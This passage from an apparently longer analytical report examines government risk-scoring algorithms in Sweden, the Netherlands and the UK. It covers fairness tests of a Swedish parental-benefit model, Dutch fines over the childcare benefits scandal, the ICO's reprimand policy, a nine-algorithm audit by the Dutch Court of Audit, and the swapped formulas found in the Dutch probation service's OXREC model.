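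This model would fail the inspectorate's test because group A makes half of all the mistakes but accounts for 80 of the 120 that the model finds, or two-thirds. The test is equivalent to comparing detection rates, a standard measure of fairness. The model finds 40% of the mistakes in group A and 20% of those in group B.

The method also avoids a weakness of the false positive rate. Suppose that 10% of one group and 30% of another make mistakes, and that the model finds 40% of the mistakes in each group with a precision of 50%. The false positive rate will be about 4% in the first group and 17% in the second, only because the second group makes more mistakes. This model would pass the inspectorate's test. The agency's complaint about the method was therefore weak.

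The agency came close to making a better objection in 2024, when its head of analytics, Anders Viseth, defended the models as accurate and cost-effective. The cases the model picked in the 2017 data amount to about half a percent of applicants. An agency that can check so few people, and wants to find as many mistakes as possible, will choose the riskiest applications. If these are concentrated in one group, the model will catch a larger share of that group's mistakes and fail the inspectorate's test, even if every score is accurate. Catching an equal share of each group's mistakes might then require the agency to pass over some high-risk applications, and statistics cannot settle whether it should.

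Viseth also argued that being selected did not disadvantage anyone, because an investigator decided each case on its merits. That might answer a charge of wrongly refusing benefits, but the inspectorate had tested who was selected for checks. The delay and intrusion of a check come before the investigator decides the case. The agency had also designed a procedure to test whether its selections treated people equally. When the journalists asked why it needed this test if selection did no harm, the agency replied only that the procedure was "appropriate".

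### The journalists get the dataset

In October 2021, Lighthouse Reports first asked the agency for information about its risk scoring. The agency refused that request and nearly all the later ones, saying disclosure would help people cheat. As an experiment, the journalists requested figures the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it told them the figures were confidential.

The agency's argument for secrecy is somewhat persuasive for the model's inputs, and the agency told Computer Weekly that an administrative court of appeal had upheld its position. The argument is much weaker for error rates by sex or country of birth, because applicants can't change where they were born to avoid a check, and the inspectorate had already published results of this kind.

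The journalists then found the 2018 report and asked the inspectorate for the data behind it. The inspectorate released the data, which the agency had refused to hand over. In November 2024 the two outlets published their analysis, which eight academics had reviewed in part. The table gives their main results, each calculated as the first group's rate divided by the second group's.

| Groups compared | Chance of selection | False positive rate | Precision |
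|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Without and with a university degree | 3.3 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below and above the median | 3.0 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

The results for women are the hardest for the agency to defend, and cost-effectiveness does little to justify them. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, but the model selected women more than one and a half times as often, and its flags on women were slightly less likely to be right.

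Foreign background is a more difficult case. Flags on people with a foreign background were right more often than flags on people with a Swedish background, so an agency that cared only about its hit rate could argue for checking more of them. But people with a foreign background accounted for a larger share of the mistakes the model found than of all the mistakes made. Those who had made no mistake were also 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as people with a Swedish background who had made none.

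The random sample was fairly small, so chance could shift a group's share of the mistakes by several percentage points. The journalists resampled the data 10,000 times to check for this and reported significant differences on all six of their fairness measures. They had no access to the model and could not explain the differences. They also could not combine characteristics to see, for example, whether immigrant women fared worst. Their data were seven years old, and the agency refused to supply newer figures but did not dispute the analysis.

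#### A fairness test the old model passes

The scoring continued after the inspectorate's report, but the agency later drew up its own equal-treatment procedure, which the journalists obtained. In the first step, the agency compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selects. The group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has moved by more than 30 percentage points. Only for groups that fail does the agency take the second step, comparing the group's share of the flags with its share of the correct flags and allowing a gap of 10 points. If a group fails both steps, a unit in the legal department decides whether the agency may use the model anyway.

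The invented model above would pass the first step because Group A makes up 50% of applicants and 67% of those flagged, which is well within the limits. Nobody would then examine the errors. Lighthouse Reports calculated that the limits would allow a model to select nearly four times as many women as men.

When the journalists ran the 2017 data through the procedure, only university graduates failed the first step, because their share had halved. Every group passed the second step. By the agency's own standard, the model the inspectorate had faulted needed no adjustment. The agency confirmed that it uses the procedure but would not release any results.

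### A data protection case without a ruling

The legality of the scoring was also disputed. According to Amnesty International, the agency's own data protection officer warned in 2020 that the agency had no legal basis for profiling people. Amnesty called for an end to the system after the journalists published. The agency maintained that the system fully complied with Swedish law.

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, could have settled the matter. In June 2025 it opened a case to examine how the agency used personal data to select parents for checks, and whether this complied with the GDPR. The agency replied on 5 September that it had used a machine-learning risk profile, but had withdrawn it just over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. On 18 November IMY closed the case in a two-page decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025). It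 saw no reason to investigate further because the processing it had meant to examine had ended.

#### Why the agency withdrew the model

Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* quotes the agency as saying it had stopped using the model "to assess whether it complies with the new European AI regulation". The agency said it did not plan to resume because it now received absence data from employers, which it expected to be fairly accurate. Both reasons are plausible. Employer records show directly whether a parent was at work on a day they claimed for, which reduces the need to guess from a profile.

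Neither reason rules out outside pressure. The agency kept scoring parents for seven years after the inspectorate's finding, then stopped within about eight months of the newspaper articles and about two months of the authority's first questions. The timing suggests that publicity and the open case contributed, but it is not enough to separate their effect from that of the EU AI Act or the new data.

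The inspectorate's finding did not stop the scoring, but its data request placed a copy of the evidence with a second public body, outside the agency's control. Without that copy, the journalists would have had no outcomes to test. The copy would not have existed if the inspectorate had read only the agency's policies.

#### What the closed case left undecided

The withdrawal protected future applicants from this model. It left open whether the agency had a legal basis for profiling parents, which matters for any similar model it might build for another benefit. Parents whom the model had wrongly flagged since 2013 got no official finding to support a claim for redress. The decision also relies on the agency's own account of the withdrawal and mentions no independent check of it.

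The authority's reasoning is understandable, since investigating a system that no longer runs takes staff away from systems still in use. But it could have reprimanded the agency for any past breaches, much as Australia's ombudsman declared the Targeted Compliance Framework's cancellations unlawful after they had stopped. If withdrawal reliably ends a case, an agency can run a doubtful model until someone asks about it, then switch it off without having to defend it.

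The question is likely to return, because the Swedish government wants the agency to use more AI. The government's instructions to the agency for 2026 require it to report on its progress with data and AI and on how it handles the risks (Försäkringskassan, *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete*, 2026). A government inquiry has also proposed that the agency develop its use of data to combat wrong payments. Sweden's human rights institute welcomed the idea but warned of poor transparency and discriminatory results (Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter, *Remissvar över betänkandet Ett datalyft mot fel, fusk och frånvaro*).

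### Two reviews in 2026

In a 2026 report on automation and AI in social insurance, the inspectorate found that the agency could automate more steps, but that complicated benefit rules, a shortage of reliable digital information and ageing computer systems limited how far it could go. Politicians might therefore expect too much, according to the summary in Försäkringskassan's *Svar på ISF-rapport* (2026). The inspectorate made no recommendations to the agency, which replied that it had no objections. That reply is little evidence that relations have improved since 2018, because this time the agency had no recommendations to dispute.

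*Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), an audit by Sweden's National Audit Office (Riksrevisionen), examined how seven agencies guard against ethnic discrimination in their decisions. It cited the inspectorate's 2018 study, whose finding the benefits agency had rejected that year, both as evidence that systematic differences exist and as a warning about AI. The auditors did not test any model themselves or try to measure how much discrimination occurs.

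They concluded that the agencies mostly wait for complaints and rarely look for risks on their own initiative. The benefits agency was among the more active. It has a method in which colleagues listen to one another's telephone inquiries and observe case discussions. It has also found that caseworkers tend to assume that people with foreign-sounding names don't speak Swedish, so they write to them instead of phoning, which can slow their cases. These methods can reveal a caseworker's prejudice, but detecting that a model flags one group too often requires statistics on outcomes. The agency had occasionally compared how often it rejected claims from people born in Sweden and people born abroad, but not to look for discrimination. Only the police had used such a comparison for that purpose.

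Several agencies told the auditors they were unsure whether data protection law let them collect the information they would need. They had reason to be unsure, because data on ethnic origin are sensitive and Swedish authorities have misused them in the past. But Riksrevisionen noted that country of birth does not always count as sensitive data, and that most of the agencies had never investigated what the law allowed.

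Sweden also has an Equality Ombudsman, who can investigate the benefits agency's decisions for discrimination. The office works mainly from individual complaints, and its guidelines count the lack of an identifiable victim as a reason not to open a case. This approach is poorly suited to risk scoring because parents who don't know a model selected them have little reason to suspect discrimination and complain. According to the auditors, no complaint about ethnic discrimination in official decisions had led to consequences for any of the seven agencies. They recommended that the Equality Ombudsman consider opening investigations even when no victim has come forward.

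## Fines and audits after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Sweden's data protection authority closed its case on the benefits agency because the agency had already withdrawn its model. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, instead fined the tax administration a total of €6.45 million in 2021 and 2022 for uses of personal data that had already ended. Five weeks after the second fine became public, the Netherlands Court of Audit, which cannot impose fines, published a test of nine government algorithms still in use.

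### How parents became suspects

The benefits department of the Dutch tax administration paid parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare and recovered it from those it thought were not entitled to it. Between 2004 and 2019 it wrongly stopped payments to thousands of families, according to DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021). It often treated entitlement as all or nothing, so a parent who couldn't account for part of the cost might have to repay a whole year's benefit. Some households had to repay tens of thousands of euros and spent years in serious financial trouble. A parliamentary committee called this an "unprecedented injustice", and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in January 2021.

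The department had one proper reason to look at nationality, since only Dutch citizens and lawful residents can claim the benefit. But its officials also used nationality to decide whom to investigate, as the data protection authority explained in its first fine decision (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

One way the department chose applications to check was with a risk-scoring model, introduced in 2013. It used machine learning and dozens of indicators, such as the number of children in the family, to estimate how likely an application was to contain mistakes. The model scored every application each month, and an official checked the 100 with the highest scores. From at least March 2016 until October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Not being Dutch could raise the score when other indicators were also present.

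Officials also searched their databases by nationality when they looked for organised fraud. From July 2013 they compiled regular counts of applications from each nationality. When they suspected a group of committing fraud, they looked up its members' nationalities, because they thought a group from one background was more likely to be organised. In 2014 they requested extra data on every benefit applicant with Ghanaian nationality, including 6,074 people who had claimed childcare benefit.

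The model played a limited part in the scandal. Checking 100 applications a month comes to 1,200 a year, while more than 500,000 households received the benefit. The wrongful treatment of parents also began nine years before the model was introduced, so harsh recovery rules and officials' own suspicions could do great damage without machine learning.

### The first fine

The authority received a tip about dual nationality in April 2017. In July the head of the tax administration told the authority that the benefits department held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. Both statements were wrong, and the model continued to use nationality for another 15 months. The head of the benefits department did not correct the record until April 2019.

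The Dutch authority later used its legal powers, unlike Australia's ombudsman, whom officials also misled about Robodebt in 2017. In September 2019 it formally demanded information that the tax administration had failed to supply despite three deadline extensions. It also demanded all the database searches in which officials had asked for applicants' nationality. These searches did not support the claim that nationality helped to detect fraud.

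The authority found three violations, and the finance minister, who was legally responsible for the data, disputed none of them:

- The department had stored the second nationalities of Dutch citizens from January 2014 to June 2020, although Dutch nationality alone was enough to qualify for the benefit.
- It had used nationality as an indicator in the risk model.
- It had used nationality to search for organised fraud from 2013 to February 2019.

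The authority ruled that the model's "Dutch or not Dutch" indicator was unnecessary, and therefore unlawful, because the department had a less intrusive option. Many people who aren't Dutch are entitled to the benefit, so the indicator is a poor guide to who qualifies. The department could instead have asked whether the applicant was Dutch, was an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality, or held a valid residence permit. The indicator was also discriminatory, because it exposed foreigners to more checks without an objective reason.

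Unlike the Swedish inspectorate, the Dutch authority did not need data on outcomes to show unequal treatment, because nationality was on the list of indicators. Reading that list would not have been enough if the model had used a stand-in for nationality, such as a postcode.

#### How the authority set the amount

The legal maximum was €20 million, but the authority's own policy placed these violations in a category with fines of €300,000 to €750,000. It raised all three fines to the top of that range because the violations were serious and the department had been negligent and cooperated poorly. It then judged €750,000 too little for the two discriminatory practices, so it moved them up a category and fined the minister €1 million for each. The finding of discrimination therefore added €500,000, bringing the total to €2.75 million.

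The false statements of 2017 counted as poor cooperation, but nobody can tell how much they added to the fines, because the other factors might have raised the fines to the top of the range anyway. A more serious problem is that the ministry was fined, not the officials who had given the wrong answers.

#### What had already stopped

All three practices had ended almost 17 months before the fine, so the investigation is more likely than the fine to have stopped them. The authority's predecessor had advised against storing second nationalities in 2012, but this had no effect on the department. The clean-up began in the summer of 2019, during the investigation, and the searches by nationality also ended that year. Parliament and the press were pursuing the scandal by then too, so the changes cannot be credited to the authority alone.

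In a letter published as Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), the junior finance minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, apologised and promised not to contest the fine. The department had stopped using the risk model altogether in July 2020 and was testing a replacement on 500 housing benefit applications. The new model had no learned weights. It flagged the item in an application that might be wrong, so that caseworkers could explain the check to the applicant. The government also set up an inspectorate for taxes, benefits and customs, which started work in January 2022.

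### The blacklist

The second decision, in April 2022, concerned a tax administration list of suspected fraudsters. The list included some of the parents affected by the childcare scandal, but it extended well beyond benefits (DutchNews, 2022). It held more than 540,000 entries on over 270,000 people, including hundreds of minors.

An entry could affect someone for years. Officials sometimes labelled a person a fraudster without a proper investigation, and when an investigation cleared someone, they often didn't record that. The tax administration automatically refused requests for a payment plan from people on the list. It did not tell them they were listed, even when they asked what data it held about them. Internal documents also showed officials treating personal traits as signs of fraud, such as Turkish or Moroccan nationality, donations to mosques, and large deductions for medicines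 by people whose surnames ended in "-ić".

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens imposed six fines, which it built up from standard starting amounts:

| Violation | Starting amount | Change | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legal basis for the list | €725,000 | +€275,000 | €1,000,000 |
| No clear purpose set in advance | €525,000 | +€225,000 | €750,000 |
| Wrong and outdated information | €525,000 | +€225,000 | €750,000 |
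| Information kept too long | €525,000 | +€225,000, then −€500,000 | €250,000 |
| Poor security | €310,000 | +€190,000 | €500,000 |
| Privacy adviser consulted too late | €310,000 | +€140,000 | €450,000 |

The €500,000 reduction reflected an overlap, because an agency with no legal basis for holding data should not keep it for any length of time. The €3.7 million total is less than €14 per person on the list.

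Again the practice had ended before the fine, this time by two years. The tax administration had concluded in January 2019 that the list broke the GDPR but kept using it until February 2020. It had also carried out a data protection impact assessment without consulting its data protection officer, the in-house adviser on privacy law. It asked for the officer's advice a year later, after journalists had begun asking about the list.

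### Whether the state should fine itself

The GDPR lets each country decide whether to allow fines on public bodies. More than a third of the countries in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) impose no such fines, and another third reduce them, according to the *Post-implementation review* (2024) by the ICO, the British regulator. The rest have no special rules for public bodies. Dutch law allows fines of up to €20 million on ministers.

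Critics in the Netherlands objected that the money never left the state. Harrie Verbon, an emeritus professor of public finance, told the broadcaster RTL Nieuws that it would move from one pot to another within the same ministry, and he thought nobody would be worse off. The authority replied that the money would go to the treasury, which could spend it on something else, such as care for the elderly. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reported both views.

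Verbon was wrong about the ministry. Marnix van Rij, the junior minister for taxation, explained the payment in van Dijk and Van Rij's *Vragen van het lid Inge van Dijk (CDA)* (2022), a set of written answers to a member of parliament. The fine came out of the tax administration's budget, and the state recorded it as income for the justice ministry. The tax administration therefore lost the money, at least until the next budget. If that budget made up the loss, as Verbon expected, his argument would hold. Van Rij also declined the member's suggestion to reserve the money for legal help for taxpayers.

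A fine may still be useful if the attention it attracts matters more than the sum. The public broadcaster NOS reported a "record fine", and its report prompted the questions in parliament. In its second decision, the authority also blamed the tax administration, the ministry's senior officials and the minister for years of carelessness, negligence and even discrimination. It could have published the same findings in a reprimand, but that would probably have drawn less coverage.

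Fines also set precedents. The authority treated the first fine as an earlier offence when it calculated the second, which helped push the largest part of the second fine into a higher category. It also fined other public bodies, including the foreign ministry, which paid €565,000 in 2022 for poor security in visa applications, according to Holla's *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023). But the tax administration's ministers accepted both fines, so no court tested the authority's reading of the law.

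It's harder to show that the fines changed how the tax administration behaved. By April 2022 it had designed a replacement for the blacklist and submitted it to the authority for prior consultation, promising to adjust it if necessary before restarting the process (Van Rij's letter in Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022)). It should have taken that step with the original. But the replacement was part of a repair programme that began in October 2020, before either fine.

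An order is more useful than a fine when a practice is still going on. The authority had issued such an order against the same minister, banning the tax administration from putting citizens' personal identification numbers in their VAT numbers as of January 2020.

### The British preference for reprimands

The United Kingdom's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), may fine public bodies but usually chooses not to. In an open letter to them (ICO, 2022), Commissioner John Edwards argued that these fines don't affect shareholders or directors the way fines on companies do. They come out of the budget for services, so the victims of a breach "get punished twice". For a two-year trial, the ICO would rely mainly on public reprimands and its other powers, and keep fines for the worst cases.

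The ICO's economists, who had not helped to design the policy, reviewed the trial in 2024. The ICO had issued 60 reprimands to public bodies, 54% more than in the previous two years. It had fined four public bodies a total of £1.2 million, and estimated that the fines would have totalled £23.2 million without the policy.

A survey of 22 data protection officers in central government found mixed effects. Twenty said published reprimands were important for learning from others' mistakes, and nearly half reported new or improved procedures because of the policy. But when asked whether more contact with the ICO had improved compliance, eight said it had and eight saw no change. All this evidence comes from a small group of people whose standing at work depends partly on whether their bosses take the regulator seriously.

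Local councils, hospitals and police forces had less contact with the ICO, and some of their data protection officers were more negative, saying that the weaker threat of fines made it harder to get staff and keep managers' attention. Even in central government, one officer said the department's lawyers had described the risk of enforcement as low. Another said it helped that the ICO had still fined some bodies, because the threat remained real. Reprimands may therefore work partly because the ICO still imposes fines.

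*Alternative ICO Annual Report* (2024), by the campaigners at Open Rights Group, called the policy a controversial experiment and the ICO's approach to enforcement overly cautious. Alex Lawrence-Archer, a data protection solicitor quoted by Computer Weekly, objected more specifically that a reprimand does not oblige anyone to do anything, so if a public body ignores it, the ICO has to begin a new enforcement action. The ICO could avoid this by issuing enforcement notices, which bind a public body without fining it. Edwards had promised to use them more, but the ICO's own review found that it used them less than expected.

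Critics also accused the ICO of inconsistency over a data breach at the Ministry of Defence. The law firm DAC Beachcroft writes in *PR and penalties* that the ICO considered the breach serious enough for a fine but took no action, partly because the ministry had already spent so much public money responding to it.

The ICO kept the policy and published clearer criteria for fines in its *Public sector approach* (2025). Cases that may justify a fine include discrimination or bias from automated decisions, a high degree of negligence, and repeat offences. The Dutch tax administration would have met all three criteria. The two countries might therefore have treated this scandal similarly, although the British fine could have been smaller. In 2024, for example, the ICO reduced a proposed fine on Northern Ireland's police from £5.6 million to £750,000.

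### The audit of nine algorithms

More than four years passed between the tip to the Dutch authority and its first fine. Auditors don't have to wait for a tip, or prove that anyone broke the law. The Netherlands Court of Audit found in its 2021 study that the government had no common set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the court consulted many public bodies and developed its own. It then applied them to nine algorithms and published the results on 18 May 2022.

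The framework covers five subjects: governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT security and ethics. On governance, for example, auditors ask who is responsible if an outside company runs the system. On the model and its data, they ask whether the agency checks the algorithm for bias and makes sure it works properly. The privacy questions include whether the agency has assessed the risks to personal data, and the IT security questions include whether it controls who can get into the system.

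Three algorithms met all the basic requirements and six did not:

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Decides whether someone is medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks whether benefit payments are in order | Passed |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | Failed: no check for bias |
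| Migration directorate | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | Failed: responsibilities not agreed with supplier |
| National Office for Identity Data | Judges the quality of passport photographs | Failed: could not verify the results |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Helps to decide on COVID-19 support for businesses | Failed: weak IT security |
| Benefits department | Helps to award housing benefit | Failed: weak IT security |
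| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses applications for state pensions | Failed: weak IT security |

Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The benefits department, which had used nationality against parents claiming childcare benefits, was among those that failed, this time because of weak IT security. Poor security was also one of the grounds for the blacklist fine a month earlier.

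The Court chose algorithms that had a large effect on people or a high risk of misuse, so the two-thirds failure rate can't be applied to all Dutch government algorithms. The sample did include simple systems, such as the one that sends out traffic fines.

#### The passport photographs

The National Office for Identity Data had hired others to develop and manage the software that judges passport photographs, without agreeing who was responsible for what. The office could not independently verify that the software judged them correctly, and it had not assessed the consequences for data protection. The Court warned that this could lead to discrimination.

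Suppose the software wrongly rejected 1% of good photographs of light-skinned people and 5% of good photographs of dark-skinned people. Each rejection would look like an ordinary rejection of a bad photograph. The office could discover the difference only by running the software on photographs it knew to be good and comparing the rejection rates for the two groups. If it couldn't do that, it had to trust the supplier.

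The Court found missing safeguards, but it did not establish that the software discriminated or that the police forecasts were biased. The Swedish inspectorate, by contrast, had measured a model's actual results. The Court's method allowed it to cover nine very different systems in one audit, but an algorithm can pass and still make bad predictions. Dutch inspectors later examined the probation service's risk models more closely, reading the code.

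#### How the government responded

By 2022 Van Huffelen, who had accepted the first fine, was state secretary for digitisation. She acted immediately on the audit and promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. But the Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with her intentions. Both came under a different ministry, Justice and Security. The Court could only recommend that the responsible minister ask them to deal with the risks.

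The Court also warned against switching algorithms off too readily. The Social Insurance Bank had stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, so its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. A reviewer that judges success by the number of systems withdrawn would miss these drawbacks.

### The 2024 count and the missing follow-up

In 2024 the Court asked central government bodies which AI systems they had. They reported 433 and were using 120 of them in practice, not just as experiments, according to *Netherlands* (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026), a survey of the country's law on automated decisions. Most of the systems did not directly affect citizens or businesses. For example, they helped officials process information or made internal work more efficient. Others supported inspections and law enforcement.

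Only about 5% of the systems appeared in the government's public algorithm register, a website where public bodies describe their algorithms, give each a risk category and state whether they have carried out an impact assessment. Municipalities have contributed most of the entries. Many of the missing systems were experiments or internal tools, which makes the low share less worrying. But people cannot rely on the register to find out whether an AI system helped select them for an inspection. Like the Court's 2021 list of algorithms, the count covers only what public bodies chose to report.

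The main recommendations of the nine-algorithm audit were to put agreements with suppliers in writing and monitor them, protect algorithms with proper IT security, and check regularly for bias. It is hard to tell from the Netherlands Court of Audit's monitoring how far ministries had carried these out by 2026. The Court periodically asks ministries what they have done about its recommendations and relies on their own answers. Its 2025 round covered audits from 2021 and 2023 but not the nine-algorithm audit of 2022, and the Court kept the results in an internal database without publishing a separate report. The public therefore cannot learn from that round whether the police now check their forecasts for bias, or whether the identity office can verify its photograph software.

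## The Dutch probation service and the inspectors who read its code

The Court of Audit had mostly checked for safeguards. In 2025 another Dutch reviewer, the Justice and Security Inspectorate, went further and compared a risk-scoring model's code with the formula it was supposed to follow. The model, OXREC, estimates how likely suspects and offenders are to commit another crime. The inspectorate found that the probation service had run it incorrectly ever since introducing it in 2018.

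### How a score reaches the courtroom

The Dutch probation service consists of three organisations. They advise prosecutors, courts and the prison service on a person's circumstances, the risk of reoffending, and conditions that might reduce that risk, such as treatment or a ban on entering certain places.

Researchers at the University of Oxford published the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OXREC) in 2016, after training it on the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. The Dutch version uses thirteen characteristics: sex, age, length of detention, whether the offence was violent, earlier violent offences, marital status, education, employment, income, a score for the person's neighbourhood, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems.

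Each answer has a parameter, a number that raises or lowers the person's total. In the calculation for violent reoffending, for example, being a woman subtracts 1.364 and misusing drugs adds 0.4117. A formula then turns the total into a probability of reoffending within one or two years. For reoffending of any kind, a probability below 30% counts as low risk, 30% to 50% as medium and above 50% as high. For violent reoffending, the boundaries are 10% and 30%.

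Probation officers had to complete OXREC for everyone they advised on, and they did so more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The software put the percentage and the category into the officer's report, which went to the prosecutor or the court. Officers could depart from the score if they gave reasons, and the judge decided the sentence. The inspectorate found 97 published rulings that mentioned an OXREC estimate, but Dutch courts publish only some of their rulings.

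### What the inspectors examined

Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* describes an investigation that ran from January to October 2025. The inspectors first asked the probation service which algorithms it used. It listed seven, and they chose the four that predict reoffending: OXREC and three models for male sex offenders. They then combined several kinds of evidence:

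| Evidence | What it revealed about OXREC |
|---|---|
| Scientific studies and design documents | The formulas and parameters the software should have used |
| Program code | The formulas and parameters it did use |
| Version history | The faults dated from 2018 |
| Policy documents and interviews with managers and privacy staff | Nobody had overall responsibility for maintaining the model |
| Training material and interviews with five probation officers | The service sometimes encouraged staff to follow the score |
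| Simulation | How far the faults could change a result |

The inspectors used the version history, the log in which programmers record each change to the code, to rule out a recent update as the cause. They also interviewed outsiders, including the data protection authority and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

The Oxford researchers had published OXREC's formulas and parameters, so the inspectors could compare the code with a source that the probation service didn't control.

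The inspectors found no coding errors in the three models for sex offenders, which simply add up points. They did question the evidence for those models, because nobody appeared to have tested two of the three on Dutch offenders.

### The swapped formulas

Before the service adopted OXREC, its developers tested it on 15,401 Dutch offenders from 2011 and 2012. It greatly overestimated their risk because they reoffended less than the Swedes had. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, therefore adjusted the formulas for the Netherlands, with one version for people leaving prison and another for people who had not been detained. For reoffending of any kind within two years, the formulas are:

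| Person | Formula for the risk | Risk if the total is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Detained | 1 − 0.4450^exp(0.8604 × total) | 55.5% |
| Not detained | 1 − 0.5612^exp(0.7741 × total) | 43.9% |

The total is the sum of the person's parameters after a small fixed adjustment, and exp is the exponential function, which equals 1 when the total is zero. The probation service's software had swapped the two formulas. A detained person with a total of zero should have scored 55.5%, a high risk, but scored 43.9%, a medium one. Someone with the same total who had not been detained should have been rated a medium risk but was rated high.

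Another fault cancelled the swap for many prisoners. The software treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. Because of the swap, these people then got the formula for detained people, which was the right one. Sorting the developers' Dutch sample by these rules shows how many people each combination would have affected:

| Person | Formula the software used | Effect of the swap | People in the Dutch sample |
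|---|---|---|---|
| Not detained | Detained | Score too high | 6,329 |
| Detained for under 6 months | Detained | None | 6,938 |
| Detained for 6 months or more | Not detained | Score too low | 1,962 |

The remaining 172 people had no recorded length of detention.

### The drug parameter and the missing illnesses

In the calculation for general reoffending, drug misuse should have added 0.571 to the total, but the software added 0.512. Leaving the swap aside, this makes the total 0.059 too low for a detained drug user whose correct risk is exactly 50%. Multiplying 0.059 by 0.8604 gives about 0.051, and exp(−0.051) is about 0.95, so the calculated chance of not reoffending rises from 50% to 0.5^0.95, or about 51.7%. The calculated risk falls to 48.3%, which moves the person from the boundary of high risk into the medium category.

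The error is less than 2 percentage points at every level of risk, so it changes the category only for drug users already close to a boundary. The swap moved the scores in the earlier example by almost 12 points.

The original OXREC also included a question about severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The developers had no Dutch data on this, so they calculated as if nobody had such an illness. That is a reasonable shortcut for checking a model on thousands of people, since only 3% of the Swedish prisoners had one. But the probation service made the same assumption when scoring individuals. An officer who knew that a man was psychotic could not enter this information, so the man's score came out too low.

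The service removed migration background from the questions because using it would have been direct discrimination. The software instead gave everyone 30.75% of the parameter for immigrants, because that was the share of the Swedish prisoners who had a migration background. The inspectorate objected that removing a characteristic properly means retraining the model, since each parameter depends on the others. The service had collected enough data since 2018 to retrain it.

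The service also defined eleven of the thirteen characteristics differently from the original model. In Sweden, for instance, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch version also counted volunteering and looking after children.

These differences may help explain why OXREC performed worse in the Netherlands. A common measure of such models is, roughly, the chance that a person who reoffends has a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5. OXREC's result fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68 in the Dutch test of violent reoffending. The inspectorate calls the Dutch result "limited", while the developers call it "moderate". In England it was 0.71, as Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*.

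The Dutch test was also evidence only for the correct formulas, which the service wasn't using. The service's software testing was too weak to reveal that the formulas had been swapped, although calculating one person's score by hand from the published formula could have revealed it.

### What the simulation measured

To estimate the effect of the faults, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all. They calculated each score twice, once with the correct formulas and all the characteristics, and once as the probation service's software did it. They then compared the risk categories:

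| Category given by the software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The software therefore put about 21% of the combinations in the wrong category for general reoffending and 6% for violent reoffending. The effect was smaller for violent reoffending because its formulas for detained and non-detained people are more alike. For general reoffending, scores that were too low were off by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and scores that were too high were off by an average of 6.2 points.

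These are percentages of simulated people, not real ones. By the inspectorate's description, the method counted each combination once, however rare it is in practice. Half of the simulated people would be women, for example, compared with 6% of the prisoners in the developers' Dutch sample. Long detentions would be as common as short ones, although only about 22% of those prisoners had served six months or more.

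The conclusion that the errors mostly made scores too low is therefore doubtful for real cases. In the Dutch sample, the swap would have raised the scores of about three times as many people as it lowered. The drug error works in the other direction but is small, and severe mental illness is rare. The probation service's current caseload may differ from that sample, but if it is similar, OXREC overstated the danger people posed more often than it understated it.

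The inspectorate stated in its press text, reprinted in Security Management's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, that the service had misjudged the risk in about a quarter of its advice. This presented 21% of the simulated combinations as about a quarter of real cases. A member of parliament then asked how many violent offenders the faulty algorithms had put back on the street early. Nobody asked how many people had wrongly appeared dangerous until another member did three days later.

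#### From a wrong score to a wrong sentence

A wrong category could affect a sentence only if it changed the officer's advice and that advice influenced the court. The inspectorate did not investigate either step, but it found reasons to think the score swayed officers. Officers' final judgement matched OXREC in 78% of cases, though many might have reached the same view without it. The software displayed the score just before asking for that judgement. A training podcast told officers that their own judgement was no more reliable than a coin toss, and suggested they check whether a low score was only one or two points from medium. For an officer who followed that suggestion, an error as small as the one in the drug parameter could matter.

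The government says nobody can now establish whether officers would have given different advice, because their advice always rested on human judgement. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), a set of written parliamentary answers, State Secretary Van Bruggen said there were no known cases of people receiving heavier sentences because of the algorithms. The government had not searched for such cases, so this is weak evidence that there were none.

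The service could probably still find out whose category was wrong. If it has enough stored answers to retrain the model, it could run the same answers through the correct formulas. It could then review the cases of people who are still in prison or under supervision, starting with those whom the swap had moved into the high-risk category. The government mentioned no such check in its answers to parliament.

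### The warning of 2020

No one noticed the swap for seven years, but the service had a public warning about a different problem. In 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a professor, argued in a Dutch law journal that OXREC's neighbourhood score might stand in for ethnicity and so lead to ethnic profiling.

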